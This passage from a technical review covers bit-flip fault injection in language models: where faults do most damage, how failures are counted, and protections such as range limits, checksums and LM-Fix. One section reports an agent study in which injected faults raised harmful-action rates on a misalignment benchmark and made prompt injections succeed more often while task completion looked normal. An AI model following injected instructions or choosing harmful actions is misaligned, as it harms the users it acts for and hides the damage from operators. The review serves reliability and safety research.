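| First token | 79.47 | 83.12 | 38.48 | 37.43 |
| Decode | 83.71 | 83.71 | 41.99 | 41.85 |

During the first-token pass on BoolQ, a computation fault lowers the score by 4.24 points and a memory fault by only 0.59. This pass processes one row, so the damaged weight doesn't corrupt a long column. The size of the error probably matters too. If flipping the top exponent bit in FP16 raises a weight from 0.01 to about 655 and the incoming activation is 0.5, the layer's output is wrong by about 328. The same flip in an output activation of 0.5 causes an error 100 times as large.

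The two studies' results are compatible because the studies place faults differently. For multiple-choice questions, Sun and colleagues inject computation faults into a random row of the layer's output. A prompt can have hundreds of rows, so few of these faults directly hit the rows from which the model scores the options. Huang and colleagues' first-token faults always hit the one row that decides the answer. In the prefill pass, where Huang and colleagues also spread their faults over the whole prompt, memory faults are slightly worse than computation faults on BoolQ and clearly worse on HumanEval.

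For written answers, memory faults are still worse than computation faults, even when the fault occurs at the first token, because the damaged weight stays in place while the model generates the rest of the text. A computation fault happens once, and if it does not change the current token, it can affect later ones only through the key-value cache.

Faults in later decode steps have no measurable effect on BoolQ, where the first token contains the answer. Their measured effect on HumanEval is small partly because Huang and colleagues allowed up to 512 tokens per answer, so in short programs some faults landed after the useful text had ended.

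They therefore looked at individual steps with Phi-3.5-mini. Errors in the first few decode steps were harder to recover from than later ones, presumably because early tokens set up the approach to the problem. For one GSM8K question, they injected 100 faults at every fourth step between 4 and 64. Accuracy stayed near 100% at most steps but fell by up to 10% at two of them. They suggest that such steps produce tokens the reasoning depends on, such as a number in a calculation, rather than a word like "the". They saw similar critical steps in other samples but could not yet predict where these would occur.

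### Late blocks, down-projections and the key-value cache

Huang and colleagues also compared the effects of computation faults in different blocks of the model, injecting them at the first token. Without a fault, Phi-3.5-mini correctly answers 85.20% of the school science questions in the ARC dataset. Accuracy was between 81.26% and 82.21% with faults in any of the first 29 of its 32 blocks, and between 80.16% and 80.39% with faults in any of the last three. The gap is only one or two points, but DeepSeek and Gemma showed the same pattern. An error in the last blocks passes through few activation functions and normalisation steps before the model outputs its token.

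Within the last block, the down-projection, which narrows the activations, was the most vulnerable part. Faults there reduced accuracy on BoolQ to 76.78% in Phi, 72.13% in DeepSeek and 74.58% in Gemma, losses of 7 to 10 points. The layer that widens the activations was the most resilient. Huang and colleagues conclude that widening dilutes an error over more numbers and narrowing concentrates it. In Phi, the widening layer turns 3,072 numbers per token into 16,384, and the down-projection turns them back into 3,072.

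A weakness of this explanation is that LLMFI's computation faults change a layer's finished output, so an error injected into the down-projection never goes through the narrowing. The layer's position may be a better explanation. The down-projection's output is added directly to the residual path, and in the last block almost nothing follows except the final scoring. An error in the widening layer still has to pass through an activation function or a multiplication by another activation, and then through the down-projection. Repeating the comparison in an early block would help separate the two explanations.

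The key-value cache was less sensitive than the weights. Flipping bits directly in the cache reduced accuracy on ARC by 0.23 points in DeepSeek and 0.78 in Phi, with little difference between keys and values. A cache entry holds information about one token in one block, so an error in it affects only later tokens that use that entry. The effect again varied widely between layers. In Phi, accuracy was 82.50% with faults in layer 8's cache and 73.33% with faults in layer 9's. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the layers' different roles in building up context, but do not establish the cause.

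Their runs also start with a new cache for every question. A commercial server may keep the cache for an opening that many prompts share, such as a long set of instructions, and reuse it for many users. A wrong entry in that cache then affects every request that reuses it, until the server discards the entry.

### One bit accounts for most of the loss

Both studies identify the top exponent bit as by far the most dangerous. For Phi on BoolQ, with computation faults during prefill, Huang and colleagues measured an accuracy of 62.79% when they flipped this bit and above 80% for every other position. Fault-free accuracy is 84.00%, so the top bit costs 21.2 points. A random flip hits it one time in 16, which gives an expected loss of

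$$\frac{84.00-62.79}{16}=1.33\text{ points}$$

The measured loss for a random bit was 1.29 points. The top exponent bit alone can account for this whole average, and the other 15 bits contribute almost nothing.

When Huang and colleagues flipped two random bits in one weight of Phi, average accuracy over the 13 tasks was 61.92%, compared with 63.97% for one flip and 65.54% without a fault. The second flip therefore raised the loss from 1.57 points to 3.62, although they describe the model as slightly less resilient than with one flip. The loss should double because a random pair of bits is twice as likely to include the top exponent bit. The remaining difference may come from combinations of flips or from chance.

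The number formats also rank the same way in both studies. Quantised integers, which store weights in eight or fewer bits, were the most robust, followed by FP16, FP32 and BF16. BF16 and FP32 have the same huge range, but a random flip is twice as likely to hit an exponent bit in BF16 because it has half as many bits in total.

### Model size and mixture of experts

Sun and colleagues tested five sizes of Qwen2.5, from 1.5 to 32 billion weights, on four multiple-choice datasets and found no clear relationship between size and resilience. They also write that larger models become increasingly vulnerable to memory faults, but this comparison does not support that claim. Chai and colleagues count model scale among the main influences on vulnerability. However, they count crashes and any changed token as failures, so a larger or longer computation can fail in more ways without losing accuracy.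 The Qwen comparison is more direct evidence about the effect of size within one model family when a single weight is flipped.

Among models of similar size from different families, performance fell by an average of 2.08% in Qwen2.5-7B, 1.92% in Llama3.1-8B and 1% in Falcon3-7B across all tasks and fault models. Sun and colleagues suspect that the wider spread of Falcon's weights and activations makes a bit flip less extreme by comparison, but they did not test this. A version of Llama3.1-8B fine-tuned for summarising was also more resilient to memory faults than the original, and they suggest this is because the extra training reinforced fluent sentence structure.

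The two studies disagree about mixture-of-experts models. Sun and colleagues compared a Llama-based model that uses two of its eight experts per token with an ordinary model built on the same design. The mixture model was slightly more vulnerable on multiple-choice questions but more resilient on translation and question answering. Only about a quarter of the tokens use a damaged expert directly, but attention spreads the error to other tokens and can change which experts they use in later blocks. When the model writes an answer, many later tokens never use the damaged expert.

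Huang and colleagues found that Phi-3.5-MoE was more robust to memory faults than the smaller Phi-3.5-mini on multiple-choice questions. During prefill on ARC, Phi-3.5-MoE lost 0.66 points and Phi-3.5-mini lost 1.38. The two models were similarly robust to computation faults. The studies differ in the models, the number format and the number of flipped bits, and the effects are small, so the results do not establish whether mixture-of-experts models are more robust on multiple-choice questions in general.

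They do agree that the router, the small layer that assigns tokens to experts, is sensitive to faults. When Sun and colleagues flipped two bits in a router weight during translation, the choice of experts changed in 78.6% of the runs. In 47.4% of those, or about 37% of all runs, at least one output token changed too. Translation quality fell by only about 2%, because a changed token is often an acceptable alternative. Huang and colleagues note that the router contains less than 0.1% of the model's parameters, so random faults seldom hit it.

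### Reasoning steps and alternative answers

Sun and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B and Falcon3-7B withstood faults better on GSM8K when they used a chain of thought, writing out their intermediate steps, than when they were told to give only the final number. GSM8K, which calls for step-by-step reasoning, was still the most fragile dataset in the experiments. With a chain of thought, computation faults barely affected accuracy, and memory faults reduced it to about 90% of the fault-free level, which was better than without the written steps. The models sometimes recovered from a wrong token before they reached the answer.

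The comparison is somewhat biased in favour of chain of thought. When the model wrote out its steps, Sun and colleagues injected computation faults only into the reasoning, so the model could still recover before answering, whereas without written steps every fault hit the answer itself. A fault in the final number after a correct chain of thought would have no later step to mask it.

Beam search can also help a model recover, because it keeps several candidate texts and returns the one with the highest overall probability, instead of always taking the highest-scoring token. If a fault inserts an unlikely token into one candidate, another can end up with a higher overall probability. With six candidates and double-bit computation faults, the specialised translation and summarisation models became more resilient, but the improvement in general-purpose models was not statistically significant.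 Two candidates gave most of the benefit, and using more only increased the running time.

### Why quantised models look safe

Sun and colleagues tested 4-bit and 8-bit versions of Qwen2.5-7B by flipping two bits in a single weight. Both kept nearly 100% of their accuracy, whereas the BF16 version lost more. A flip can turn a BF16 weight into a number with 39 digits, which is impossible with a small integer. They tested only memory faults. If a quantised model's activations are still in floating point, a flip in one of them can cause an error as extreme as in an unquantised model.

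Liu and Chen flipped roughly 200,000 bits in each trial, not two, so the collapses they saw in an 8-bit OPT-125M don't necessarily contradict this. Where a single flip was enough to cause a collapse, the damaged weight multiplied an unusually large activation $x_j$, so even a modest weight change $\Delta W$ produced a large error $x_j\,\Delta W$.

Sun and colleagues' experiment would probably have missed such weights. If the share of critical bits in Qwen2.5-7B matched the rough estimate for OPT-125M, 100,000 random double flips would have only about a 1 in 20 chance of hitting any. Even if one hit made the model collapse, that single run would change the average accuracy by at most 0.001 percentage points. An 8-bit model can therefore be safer than a BF16 model against one random weight fault and still collapse when flips accumulate or when a single flip hits one of the few weights that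 matter most.

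## How a wrong outcome is judged, from a changed number to an agent's finished task

Whether a faulted run counts as a failure depends on the test the experimenter applies to its output. Under the strictest test, a run fails if any number differs from the golden run, which is the run without a fault. Experimenters can instead check whether the top answer changed, whether the answer is wrong, or how far the quality of a text fell. Some tests are based on consequences, such as a harmful decision or a task that an agent did not finish.

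### Changed numbers and changed classes

For an ordinary program, a tester usually compares the output with the golden run bit by bit. Li and colleagues considered this misleading for image classifiers, because a classifier returns a ranked list of classes with confidence scores, and small changes in the scores rarely matter. They defined four kinds of silent data corruption (SDC) instead:

- SDC-1: the top-ranked class differs from the golden run's.
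- SDC-5: the top-ranked class is not among the golden run's top five.
- SDC-10%: the confidence score of the top-ranked class changes by more than 10%.
- SDC-20%: the same score changes by more than 20%.

Suppose the golden run ranks "truck" first with a score of 0.60 and "bus" second. If a fault lowers the score for "truck" to 0.50 but leaves it in first place, the run counts only as SDC-10%, because the score has changed by 17%. If "bus" moves into first place instead, the run counts as SDC-1 but not as SDC-5.

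For the networks with 1,000 classes, these tests gave similar rates. An error that changed the top class usually replaced it with one from outside the original top five and changed the confidence score by more than 20%. The rates differed widely for ConvNet, which has only ten classes. Half of its classes are in the top five, so SDC-5 was rare, but large changes in confidence were common.

*Evaluating Different Fault Injection Abstractions*, a 2024 comparison of injection methods, classifies a run as masked if its confidence scores match the golden run's, a "safe SDC" if the scores differ but the predicted class is the same, and a "critical SDC" if the class changes. Even a changed class may be harmless. In an example from Li and colleagues, a self-driving car mistakes a truck for a bird and may not brake. If it mistook the truck for a bus, it would presumably still brake, but SDC-1 would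 count that error too.

The definition of silent data corruption (SDC) also affects safety calculations. Li and colleagues estimate how often a chip component fails by multiplying the rate of bit flips per megabit by the component's size and its SDC probability. If a looser definition doubles the number of runs counted as SDCs, the estimated failure rate doubles too. The road-vehicle standard they cite suggests fewer than ten such failures per billion hours for the whole chip.

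### One hundred runs and four failure rates

Suppose a language model answers 100 mathematics problems and gets 70 right in the golden run. An experimenter then repeats every problem with one fault injected into each run. In 80 runs, the text does not change. In 11 runs, the wording changes but the final answer does not. In the other nine, the final answer changes. Four right answers become wrong, three wrong answers become right, and two wrong answers become different wrong answers.

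| Test for failure | Runs that fail | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any token differs from the golden run | 11 + 4 + 3 + 2 | 20% |
| The final answer differs from the golden run | 4 + 3 + 2 | 9% |
| The final answer is wrong according to the answer key | 30 − 3 + 4 | 31% |
| A right answer became wrong | 4 | 4% |

Chai and colleagues, who use the any-token test, would report 20%, while Sun and colleagues, who use the answer key, would report 31%. The model got 27 of those 31 problems wrong even without the fault. Sun and colleagues measure the fault's effect by comparing accuracy with and without it. Here, accuracy falls from 70% to 69%.

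### The golden run or the answer key

Comparing the faulty run's output with the golden run shows what the fault changed, while comparing it with the answer key shows whether the user got a correct answer. The two comparisons agree if the fault-free program is always right. Chen and colleagues state a related assumption for their injector TensorFI, that the learning algorithm and the model's parameters contain no faults, because otherwise the golden run could not serve as the reference. However, a trained network can give wrong answers even in the golden run.

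One compromise is to test only inputs that the fault-free model gets right. In the example above, this method gives 4 failures in 70 runs, or 5.7%. *Fault injection analysis of Real NVP normalising flow model* (2025) uses it for a network that detects anomalies in satellite data, and calculates the failure rate in two ways. The absolute rate uses the same fixed set of inputs for every model, so the models are easy to compare. The relative rate uses the inputs that each model classifies correctly, so a more accurate model is tested on a larger and possibly harder set. Both rates leave out every input on which a fault could have corrected a mistake.

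### Why an average hides changes in both directions

Let $a$ be the share of questions on which a fault turns a right answer into a wrong one, and $b$ the share on which it does the reverse. Then

$$\text{change in accuracy} = b - a, \qquad \text{share of questions affected} = a + b$$

In the example, accuracy changes by only one point although 7% of the questions switch between right and wrong. If $a$ and $b$ were equal, accuracy would not change, however many answers switched. Sun and colleagues saw an improvement on TruthfulQA, so $b$ was larger than $a$ there.

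The best measurements of this effect come from research on model compression. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, found that a compressed model can keep nearly the same accuracy as the original while many of its answers change from right to wrong and vice versa. They called these changes "flips", a term unrelated to bit flips. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, compared two 4-bit versions of Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 grade-school mathematics problems. Their accuracies differed by 0.58 percentage points, but 9.1% of the answers were right only in one version and 8.5% only in the other. In 1,707 comparisons of compressed models with their originals, the share of questions whose answers changed between right and wrong was typically about five times the difference in accuracy. Accuracy was identical in 145 of these comparisons, but in 128 of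 those 145 the two models got different questions right.

Compression changes nearly every weight, so a single bit flip probably affects fewer answers. The arithmetic is the same, though, and it also determines how many questions an experimenter needs. Suppose the aim is to show that a fault changes accuracy by less than a margin $m$. For an 80% chance of success at the 5% significance level, and assuming the true change is zero, Singh's formula gives

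$$n \approx \frac{2.49^2\,(a+b)}{m^2}$$

With $a+b = 0.07$ and a margin of one point, the experiment needs about 4,300 questions. An experimenter who treats the faulted and fault-free results as unrelated samples instead of paired ones has to replace $a+b$ with $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the accuracy. At an accuracy of 70%, the experiment then needs about 26,000 questions. Keeping the result for every question therefore shows changes in both directions and reduces the number of questions needed by a factor of about six.

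### Quality scores and relative losses

A translation or a summary has no single right answer, so Sun and colleagues score it by its overlap with a reference text written by a person. For translations they use BLEU, which counts how many of the model's short word sequences also occur in the reference. For summaries they use ROUGE, which compares words and longer matching sequences. For short factual answers they report both exact matches and F1, which gives partial credit. If the reference is "1912" and the model writes "April 1912", the exact-match score is 0 and F1 is 0.67.

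Scores such as BLEU change little when a fault harmlessly rewords the output. In Sun and colleagues' router experiment, BLEU fell by only 2.1%, but counting every output with any changed token as a failure would give a failure rate of about 37%.

Overlap scores can also stay high when an answer is seriously wrong. If the reference is "The patient should not take this drug with alcohol" and a fault removes "not" from the output, the other eight words still match and the single-word F1 score is 0.94. Sun and colleagues therefore read the outputs as well as scoring them, and separated distorted answers from subtly wrong ones. Wen and colleagues distinguish four kinds of corrupted output: garbled tokens, drift into another language, faulty reasoning, and stopping too early.

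To compare scores on different scales, Sun and colleagues divide each by its fault-free value:

$$\text{normalised performance} = \frac{P_{\text{with fault}}}{P_{\text{without fault}}}$$

A normalised performance of 0.95 means that the model lost 5% of its original score. Normalising can reverse the order of two results. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, computation faults at the first token lowered the score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, by 4.24 points from 83.71, a loss of 5.1%. Memory faults, also at the first token, lowered the score on MATH500, a set of harder mathematics problems, by 2.00 points from 23.33, a loss of 8.6%. The drop on BoolQ was therefore larger in points but smaller after normalising.

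Sun and colleagues report an average loss of 2.28%, which combines normalised scores of several kinds. A 2% fall in BLEU counts as much in this average as a 2% fall in correct mathematics answers, although users may care far more about one than the other.

### Weak models and fragile grading

A weak baseline distorts the measure. In the multilingual tests of Huang and colleagues, the models scored close to chance even without a fault. The three models averaged 55.72% on XCOPA, one of these tests. Each question has two options, so a model reduced to random guessing would still score 50%. The average would therefore fall by only 5.72 points, compared with 33.71 points on BoolQ.

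Computation faults at the first token lower the score by 1.35 points on XCOPA and 4.24 points on BoolQ. As a share of the fault-free score's margin over random guessing, however, the loss is larger on XCOPA, at 24% compared with 13% on BoolQ. The 24% is unreliable, because it would have been only 7% if the fault-free score had happened to be one point lower. The result therefore cannot show whether the models are more or less resilient in other languages.

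A model that is nearly guessing probably scores many answer options almost equally. Small errors can then change many of its answers but barely change its accuracy, because about as many answers become right as become wrong. The model would look fragile when its answers are compared with those from the fault-free golden run, but resilient when only its accuracy is measured.

The program that grades the answers adds its own errors. It has to find the final answer in the model's text. A strict program may accept a number only after a set phrase, while a lenient one may take the last number in the text. Singh changed only this extraction rule for one model, and the model's measured accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose from 23.2% to 56.6% with identical output. A fault that changes only the format of an answer could therefore count as a wrong answer under one rule and as masked under another.

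Huang and colleagues saw a small effect of this kind when they injected faults after the first token. These faults cannot change a multiple-choice answer, but accuracy on one test still moved by about a tenth of a point, which they attribute to noise in extracting the answers. For programming tasks, they run the generated code against the benchmark's unit tests, so they don't have to judge its wording.

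### When two fault-free runs disagree

Random token choice can make two fault-free runs disagree. Suppose an agent completes a certain task 60% of the time, and the experimenter injects a fault that has no effect. The faulted run and a single golden run will still disagree with probability

$$2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 = 48\%$$

Half of these disagreements will look like damage and half like improvement. Switching off the randomness, as Huang and colleagues do, solves the problem only if the computation itself is repeatable.

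Even without a fault, a model's output often varies between runs, because rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. BF16 cannot represent odd numbers between 256 and 512, so it rounds 256 + 1 back to 256, and adding another 1 still gives 256. Adding the two 1s first and then 256 gives 258. A GPU may add numbers in a different order when it processes a different number of requests together, and the small difference in the result can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks.

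Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much agents' scores vary without injected faults. They tested three models, each in two agent programs, on 500 real software problems and checked the fixes with unit tests. They repeated each test ten times with random sampling and ten times at temperature 0, the setting that always selects the highest-scoring token, for a total of 60,000 attempted fixes. The gap between the best and worst of ten scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. At temperature 0, Qwen3-32B's scores in one agent program ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%.

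Two runs on the same problem often diverged within the first few per cent of their tokens and then followed different strategies. With random sampling, one model solved 52.9% of the problems at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% in all five, so it both succeeded and failed on about 37% of them. On such a problem, a single fault-free "golden" run gives little evidence of whether a fault caused an agent to fail.

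### Following a fault through an agent's whole task

Rubey and colleagues extended the test from a model's answer to an agent's finished task. They made 6,814 runs on 218 tasks, more than 2,400 without a fault and more than 4,300 with one. In each faulted run, they flipped two bits in a random weight and left them flipped until the run ended, so the agent called the same damaged model at every step. Its tools and simulated environment worked normally.

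The experiments used three sets of tasks. In HomeBench, the model turns requests into commands for smart-home devices. In AgentDojo, an agent uses tools over several turns and may encounter a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker has hidden in the data it reads. Agentic Misalignment puts the model in situations where it could choose a harmful action. The experiments tested Qwen3.6-27B on all three sets, and Qwen3.8-27B and IBM's Granite4.1-30B on AgentDojo and Agentic Misalignment for comparison.

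Only AgentDojo gave the agent later turns to repair a mistake. Two common kinds of faulty output there were malformed tool calls, which the tool cannot execute, and token storms, in which the model repeats a single token until it reaches its output limit.

| Model | Frequency of malformed calls | Tasks completed despite a malformed call | Frequency of token storms | Tasks completed despite a token storm |
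|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 11.0% | 24.4% | 11.3% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 61.4% | 25.9% | 1.3% | 0% |
| Granite4.1-30B | 2.3% | 3.3% | 4.8% | 0% |

Agents recovered from malformed calls in two ways. Some detected that the intended change had not happened and sent a corrected call. Others compared their call with the tool's description and fixed the mismatch. A test that stopped at the first malformed call would have counted all these runs as failures.

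The zeros for token storms depend partly on the test program. A storm contains no valid action, so AgentDojo treats the agent as having made no progress and ends the run. The agent might sometimes recover if the program let it try again, although the damaged weight would remain and could cause another storm.

It is less clear how many malformed calls the faults caused. Rubey and colleagues give no rate of malformed calls for clean runs, and they describe the frequencies in the table both as shares of faulted runs and as shares of all tool calls. The figures for Qwen3.8-27B fit the second description better. If 61.4% of its faulted runs had contained a malformed call and only 25.9% of those runs had succeeded, it could have completed at most 54.5% of its tasks, but it reportedly completed 57.0%. It completed 51.0% in clean runs, so many of its malformed calls may be mistakes it would also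 make without faults.

### Longer outputs and plausible wrong actions

Faults also made the runs use more computation. Over all three sets of tasks, Qwen3.6-27B produced 38.0% more output tokens with a fault than without one. On HomeBench the mean rose 51.3%, from 1,656 tokens to 2,505, while the share of exactly correct responses fell only from 75.6% to 71.4%, so checking correctness alone would miss most of this effect.

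Runs with token storms account for 96.0% of the extra tokens in Rubey and colleagues' breakdown, and no agent recovered from a storm. This suggests that most of the increase did not come from recovery, although the paper describes it that way. HomeBench and Agentic Misalignment, where output grew most, allow only one turn, so the agent has no later chance to correct itself. Median output rose much less than the average, by between 3.8% and 16.6% depending on the task set. On AgentDojo, output grew by only 5.6%, and the number of turns fell by 5.1% because storms ended runs early.

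Other faults left no such obvious sign. The model wrote fluently and sent a valid command, but the command was wrong. In the published examples, an agent misread a number, changed a transaction without justification, or reported a problem to the wrong person. A format check cannot catch these errors. Rubey and colleagues say only a few faults had this effect, and they leave measuring its frequency in other settings to future work.

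### Harmful actions and prompt injections

The safety results go in both directions. The table shows each rate in clean runs and then in faulted runs.

| Model | Harmful actions (Agentic Misalignment) | Successful prompt injections (AgentDojo) | User's task completed (AgentDojo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33.3% → 42.2% | 32.7% → 32.5% | 56.0% → 52.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 5.6% → 3.4% | 2.6% → 3.0% | 51.0% → 57.0% |
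| Granite4.1-30B | 5.6% → 4.5% | 51.3% → 49.7% | 32.0% → 28.4% |

A model broken by a fault can look safe, because a model that only repeats one token does not follow an attacker's instructions. For prompt injections, Rubey and colleagues therefore compared only pairs of runs in which the agent saw the hidden instruction and completed the user's task both with and without the fault. They describe no similar control for harmful actions, so the small decreases in harmful actions for two models could come from runs in which the model produced nothing usable.

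The rise from 33.3% to 42.2% in Qwen3.6-27B is also weaker evidence than it looks. All the clean rates for harmful actions are multiples of one eighteenth, which suggests they come from few runs. If the model had 18 clean runs and 90 faulted runs, which can produce exactly these percentages, the standard error of the 8.9-point difference would be about 12 points.

Averaging over faults can hide a dangerous one. Rubey and colleagues took one two-bit fault that had made a prompt injection succeed and reran all the AgentDojo tasks with it. The attacker's success rate rose from 31.0% to 43.0% overall, and from 57.0% to 92.0% in tasks involving Slack. The agent completed 58.0% of the users' tasks, compared with 56.0% without the fault, so an operator who monitored only completed tasks would have seen nothing wrong. The researchers chose this fault because it had already caused harm, so the result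 can't be used to estimate how common such faults are.

The AgentDojo results show why Rubey and colleagues ask for firmer statistics to separate the effects of faults from ordinary variation. With faults injected, the change in the share of tasks completed ranged from a loss of 3.7 points to a gain of 6.0. Bjarnason and colleagues found differences about as large between repeated fault-free tests on software problems. They recommend running every task several times and calculating beforehand how many runs are needed to detect the expected effect. An 80% chance of detecting a fall from 56% to 52% requires about 2,400 independent clean runs and as many faulted ones. Rubey and colleagues made roughly 2,400 clean runs across all their models and tasks combined.

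## Using injected faults to test protections

Engineers also inject faults to find out how well a protection works. They repeat an experiment with the protection switched on and count how many faults it handles. That share is its coverage, which reliability engineers were estimating by fault injection long before they tested neural networks:

$$c = P(\text{handled}\mid\text{fault}) \approx \frac{\text{injected faults that the protection handles}}{\text{all injected faults}}$$

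Most faults do no harm, so a protection can have high coverage, meaning that it detects a large share of injected faults, and still prevent few failures. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 injected faults would cause a failure, and that a protection detects 900 of the 1,000. Its coverage is 90%. If the 100 missed faults are all harmless, the protection catches every harmful one, but if they include all 30 harmful ones, it prevents no failures. Some researchers therefore count only harmful faults and calculate coverage as the relative fall in the failure rate.

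### What a given coverage is worth

Let $q$ be the probability that a fault occurs during a run and $s$ the probability that it causes a failure without protection. The protection prevents a share $c$ of those failures, but it also spoils a share $f$ of the fault-free runs through false alarms. The remaining failure probability is

$$P = q\,s\,(1-c) + (1-q)\,f$$

The table assumes a fault in one run per million and a 3% chance that it causes a failure.

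| Coverage of harmful faults | Fault-free runs spoiled | Failures per billion runs |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | None | 30 |
| 93% | None | 2.1 |
| 99% | None | 0.3 |
| 93% | 1 in 36 million | 30 |
| 93% | 1% | 10 million |

A false-alarm rate of 1 in 36 million is enough to cancel the protection's benefit. By the rule of three, ruling out that rate would take more than 100 million fault-free runs with no false alarms. A much higher rate is acceptable for a protection that only raises an alarm and repeats the computation, because a false alarm then adds running time but doesn't change the answer.

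Overhead barely affects the failure probability. A run that takes 3.42% longer is exposed to faults for proportionally longer, which raises the failure rate from 2.1 per billion to about 2.2. Overhead mainly increases the hardware needed. An operator with 10,000 GPUs would need about 340 more to serve the same traffic.

### Keeping activations within a known range

Range restriction works because the most harmful errors are very large numbers. Chen, Li and Pattabiraman introduced an early version, Ranger, in *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (2020). They ran the network on sample data and recorded the smallest and largest values in each layer. They then added limits after the activation functions and after selected other layers, because an error can grow between activation functions. Tighter limits stop more faults but reduce accuracy.

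Suppose a layer's normal values lie between −4 and 6, and a fault turns 0.5 into 32,768. Replacing the faulty value with the upper limit, 6, leaves an error of 5.5, while replacing it with zero leaves an error of 0.5. But zero is the worse choice when a large value is correct, and language models produce some very large activations in normal operation.

Range limits can also take a long time to profile. Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2025) estimated in *FT2* that recording the ranges on 20% of the training data takes 4.7 to 217.5 hours on one A100 GPU, and the data may not be available. When they used limits from other datasets, OPT-6.7B lost 1.09% to 1.81% of its correct answers without any fault. The exact loss is uncertain because they tested only 50 questions, so a single answer is 2% of the total. They call the loss a significant concern because a single-bit fault causes a wrong answer in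 only 0.92% to 3.03% of unprotected runs. The comparison understates the problem, since the limits can cause errors in any run, while the fault rate applies only to runs with a fault. Even perfect protection would do more harm than good unless over a quarter of all runs contained a fault.

FT2, from Lishan Yang's group at George Mason University, avoids the profiling. While the model generates the first token of an answer, FT2 records the smallest and largest output of each protected layer. It doubles these limits and applies them to all later tokens, setting any value beyond a limit to that limit and NaN to zero. Without the doubling, Qwen2-7B gave more wrong answers than it did with no protection, because the limits cut off normal values.

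FT2 protects only layers with no activation function or scaling step before the next linear layer. Sun and colleagues found this rule by injecting faults into GPTJ-6B with every linear layer protected except one. The rate of silent data corruption was 0.29% to 0.38% when the unprotected layer was the query, key or first feed-forward layer, and 0.75% to 1.82% when it was one of the other three.

The main tests of FT2 corrupted one number in a linear layer's output by flipping one random bit, two random bits or one exponent bit. They covered seven models with up to 7.6 billion weights and counted a run as silent data corruption (SDC) only if the answer was wrong in meaning. On average, FT2 reduced the SDC rate by 92.92% and increased running time by 3.42% (8.91% in the worst case). The remaining SDC rate averaged 0.25%, compared with 0.204% when the limits came from full profiling.

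Ranger did badly in the same tests, with an average SDC rate of 2.83%. However, Sun and colleagues tested their own PyTorch version, which protected only the activation functions, and Ranger's developers had written that this was not sufficient. The result shows that limits on activation functions alone don't protect a language model, but a full adaptation of Ranger might do better.

FT2 has no limits to enforce while the model generates the first token. Sun and colleagues argue that this matters little because the step takes less than 9% of the running time and the first token is often an unimportant word such as "the". When they injected faults only during this step and corrected just the NaNs, at most 0.41% of runs failed, but the answers were 60 or 180 tokens long. In a multiple-choice test the first token is the answer, and Huang and colleagues found that computation faults during this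 step lowered Phi-3.5-mini's BoolQ score by 4.65 points. FT2's average coverage therefore does not apply to one-word answers.

### Checksums on matrix products

A checksum detects errors of any size in a matrix product by calculating its column sums in two ways. Take the activations $X$ and weights $A$ from the earlier example of how errors spread:

$$X=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&1\\2&2\end{pmatrix}\qquad A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&2\end{pmatrix}\qquad XA=\begin{pmatrix}3&4\\4&2\\4&4\end{pmatrix}$$

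The columns of $X$ add up to (6, 5). Multiplying these sums by $A$ gives (11, 10), which must equal the column sums of $XA$. If a computation fault changes the 3 in $XA$ to 103, the first column adds up to 111 and the check fails. The hardware then repeats the multiplication.

In *ReaLM*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue that repeating the work after every mismatch wastes energy, because language models tolerate many errors. Their circuit ignores small mismatches, counts the larger ones and triggers a repeat only when the count passes a threshold. They wanted to run an accelerator chip below its normal 0.9 volts, which saves energy but makes some circuits too slow to finish on time. To imitate the resulting errors, they flipped bits in the 32-bit results of INT8 matrix products. They assumed memory was correct and left out permanent faults.

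At 0.72 volts, ReaLM reduced the rise in perplexity from 18.54 to 0.29 for the layer that computes attention keys in OPT-1.3B. It added 1.42% to the chip's area and 1.79% to its power consumption. It used 23.11% less energy than earlier methods, but only about 3% less for the layers most sensitive to errors.

These results come from the same kind of fault that Xie and colleagues used to tune the thresholds. They set the thresholds to allow a perplexity rise of 0.3 and an accuracy loss of 0.5 points. In the final results, perplexity rose by 0.29, and accuracy fell by 0.47 points for a layer of LLaMA-3-8B, so the tuning worked for timing errors. For less sensitive layers, the rule deliberately lets through a few errors of any size, so it may ignore the single large error that a particle strike would cause.

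### Checking the whole model with a fixed input

*LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) checks a model's stored weights after each answer by having the model process a fixed test text and produce one token. It compares the numbers the model computed to produce that token with a stored reference, and treats any difference as damage. It withholds the answer from the user until the check passes.

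In each of ten models, the experiment flipped 500,000 random weight bits, one at a time. A longer test text produces more varied activations, so it detects more flips but takes longer to run. The table gives coverage for four of the models, with the added running time in brackets.

| Model | 1 token | 200 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, FP32 | 47.6% (0.5%) | 96.6% (7.7%) | 98.9% (28.9%) |
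| Phi 4 mini, INT8 | 34.8% (0.5%) | 99.8% (1.4%) | 99.9% (4.5%) |
| Qwen 2 7B, BF16 | 14.2% (0.7%) | 91.4% (3.4%) | 96.8% (12.5%) |
| Llama 2 13B, FP16 | 24.3% (0.4%) | 91.1% (1.0%) | 97.7% (3.5%) |

The paper's headline coverage of "more than 94%" matches the average over the ten models at 200 tokens, but five of the models fall below that figure. Tahmasivand and colleagues argue that the missed flips are safe because most were in the lowest bits and they did not meaningfully change perplexity. This defence is reasonable for random faults, and it shows why coverage of all faults can understate a protection's value. But perplexity is an average over a text, so measuring it can't rule out a flip that matters only for unusual inputs.

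After an alarm, LM-Fix clears the cache and checks again. If the damage remains, it compares each layer's output with a reference to find the damaged layer, then narrows the search to rows and columns of weights. It recovers the original values by solving linear equations, using stored reference data that take up 1.9% to 5% of the model's memory. It can repair up to 50 weights per layer, more than 100 times faster than reloading the model.

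### Finding the damaged block, with and without a clean copy

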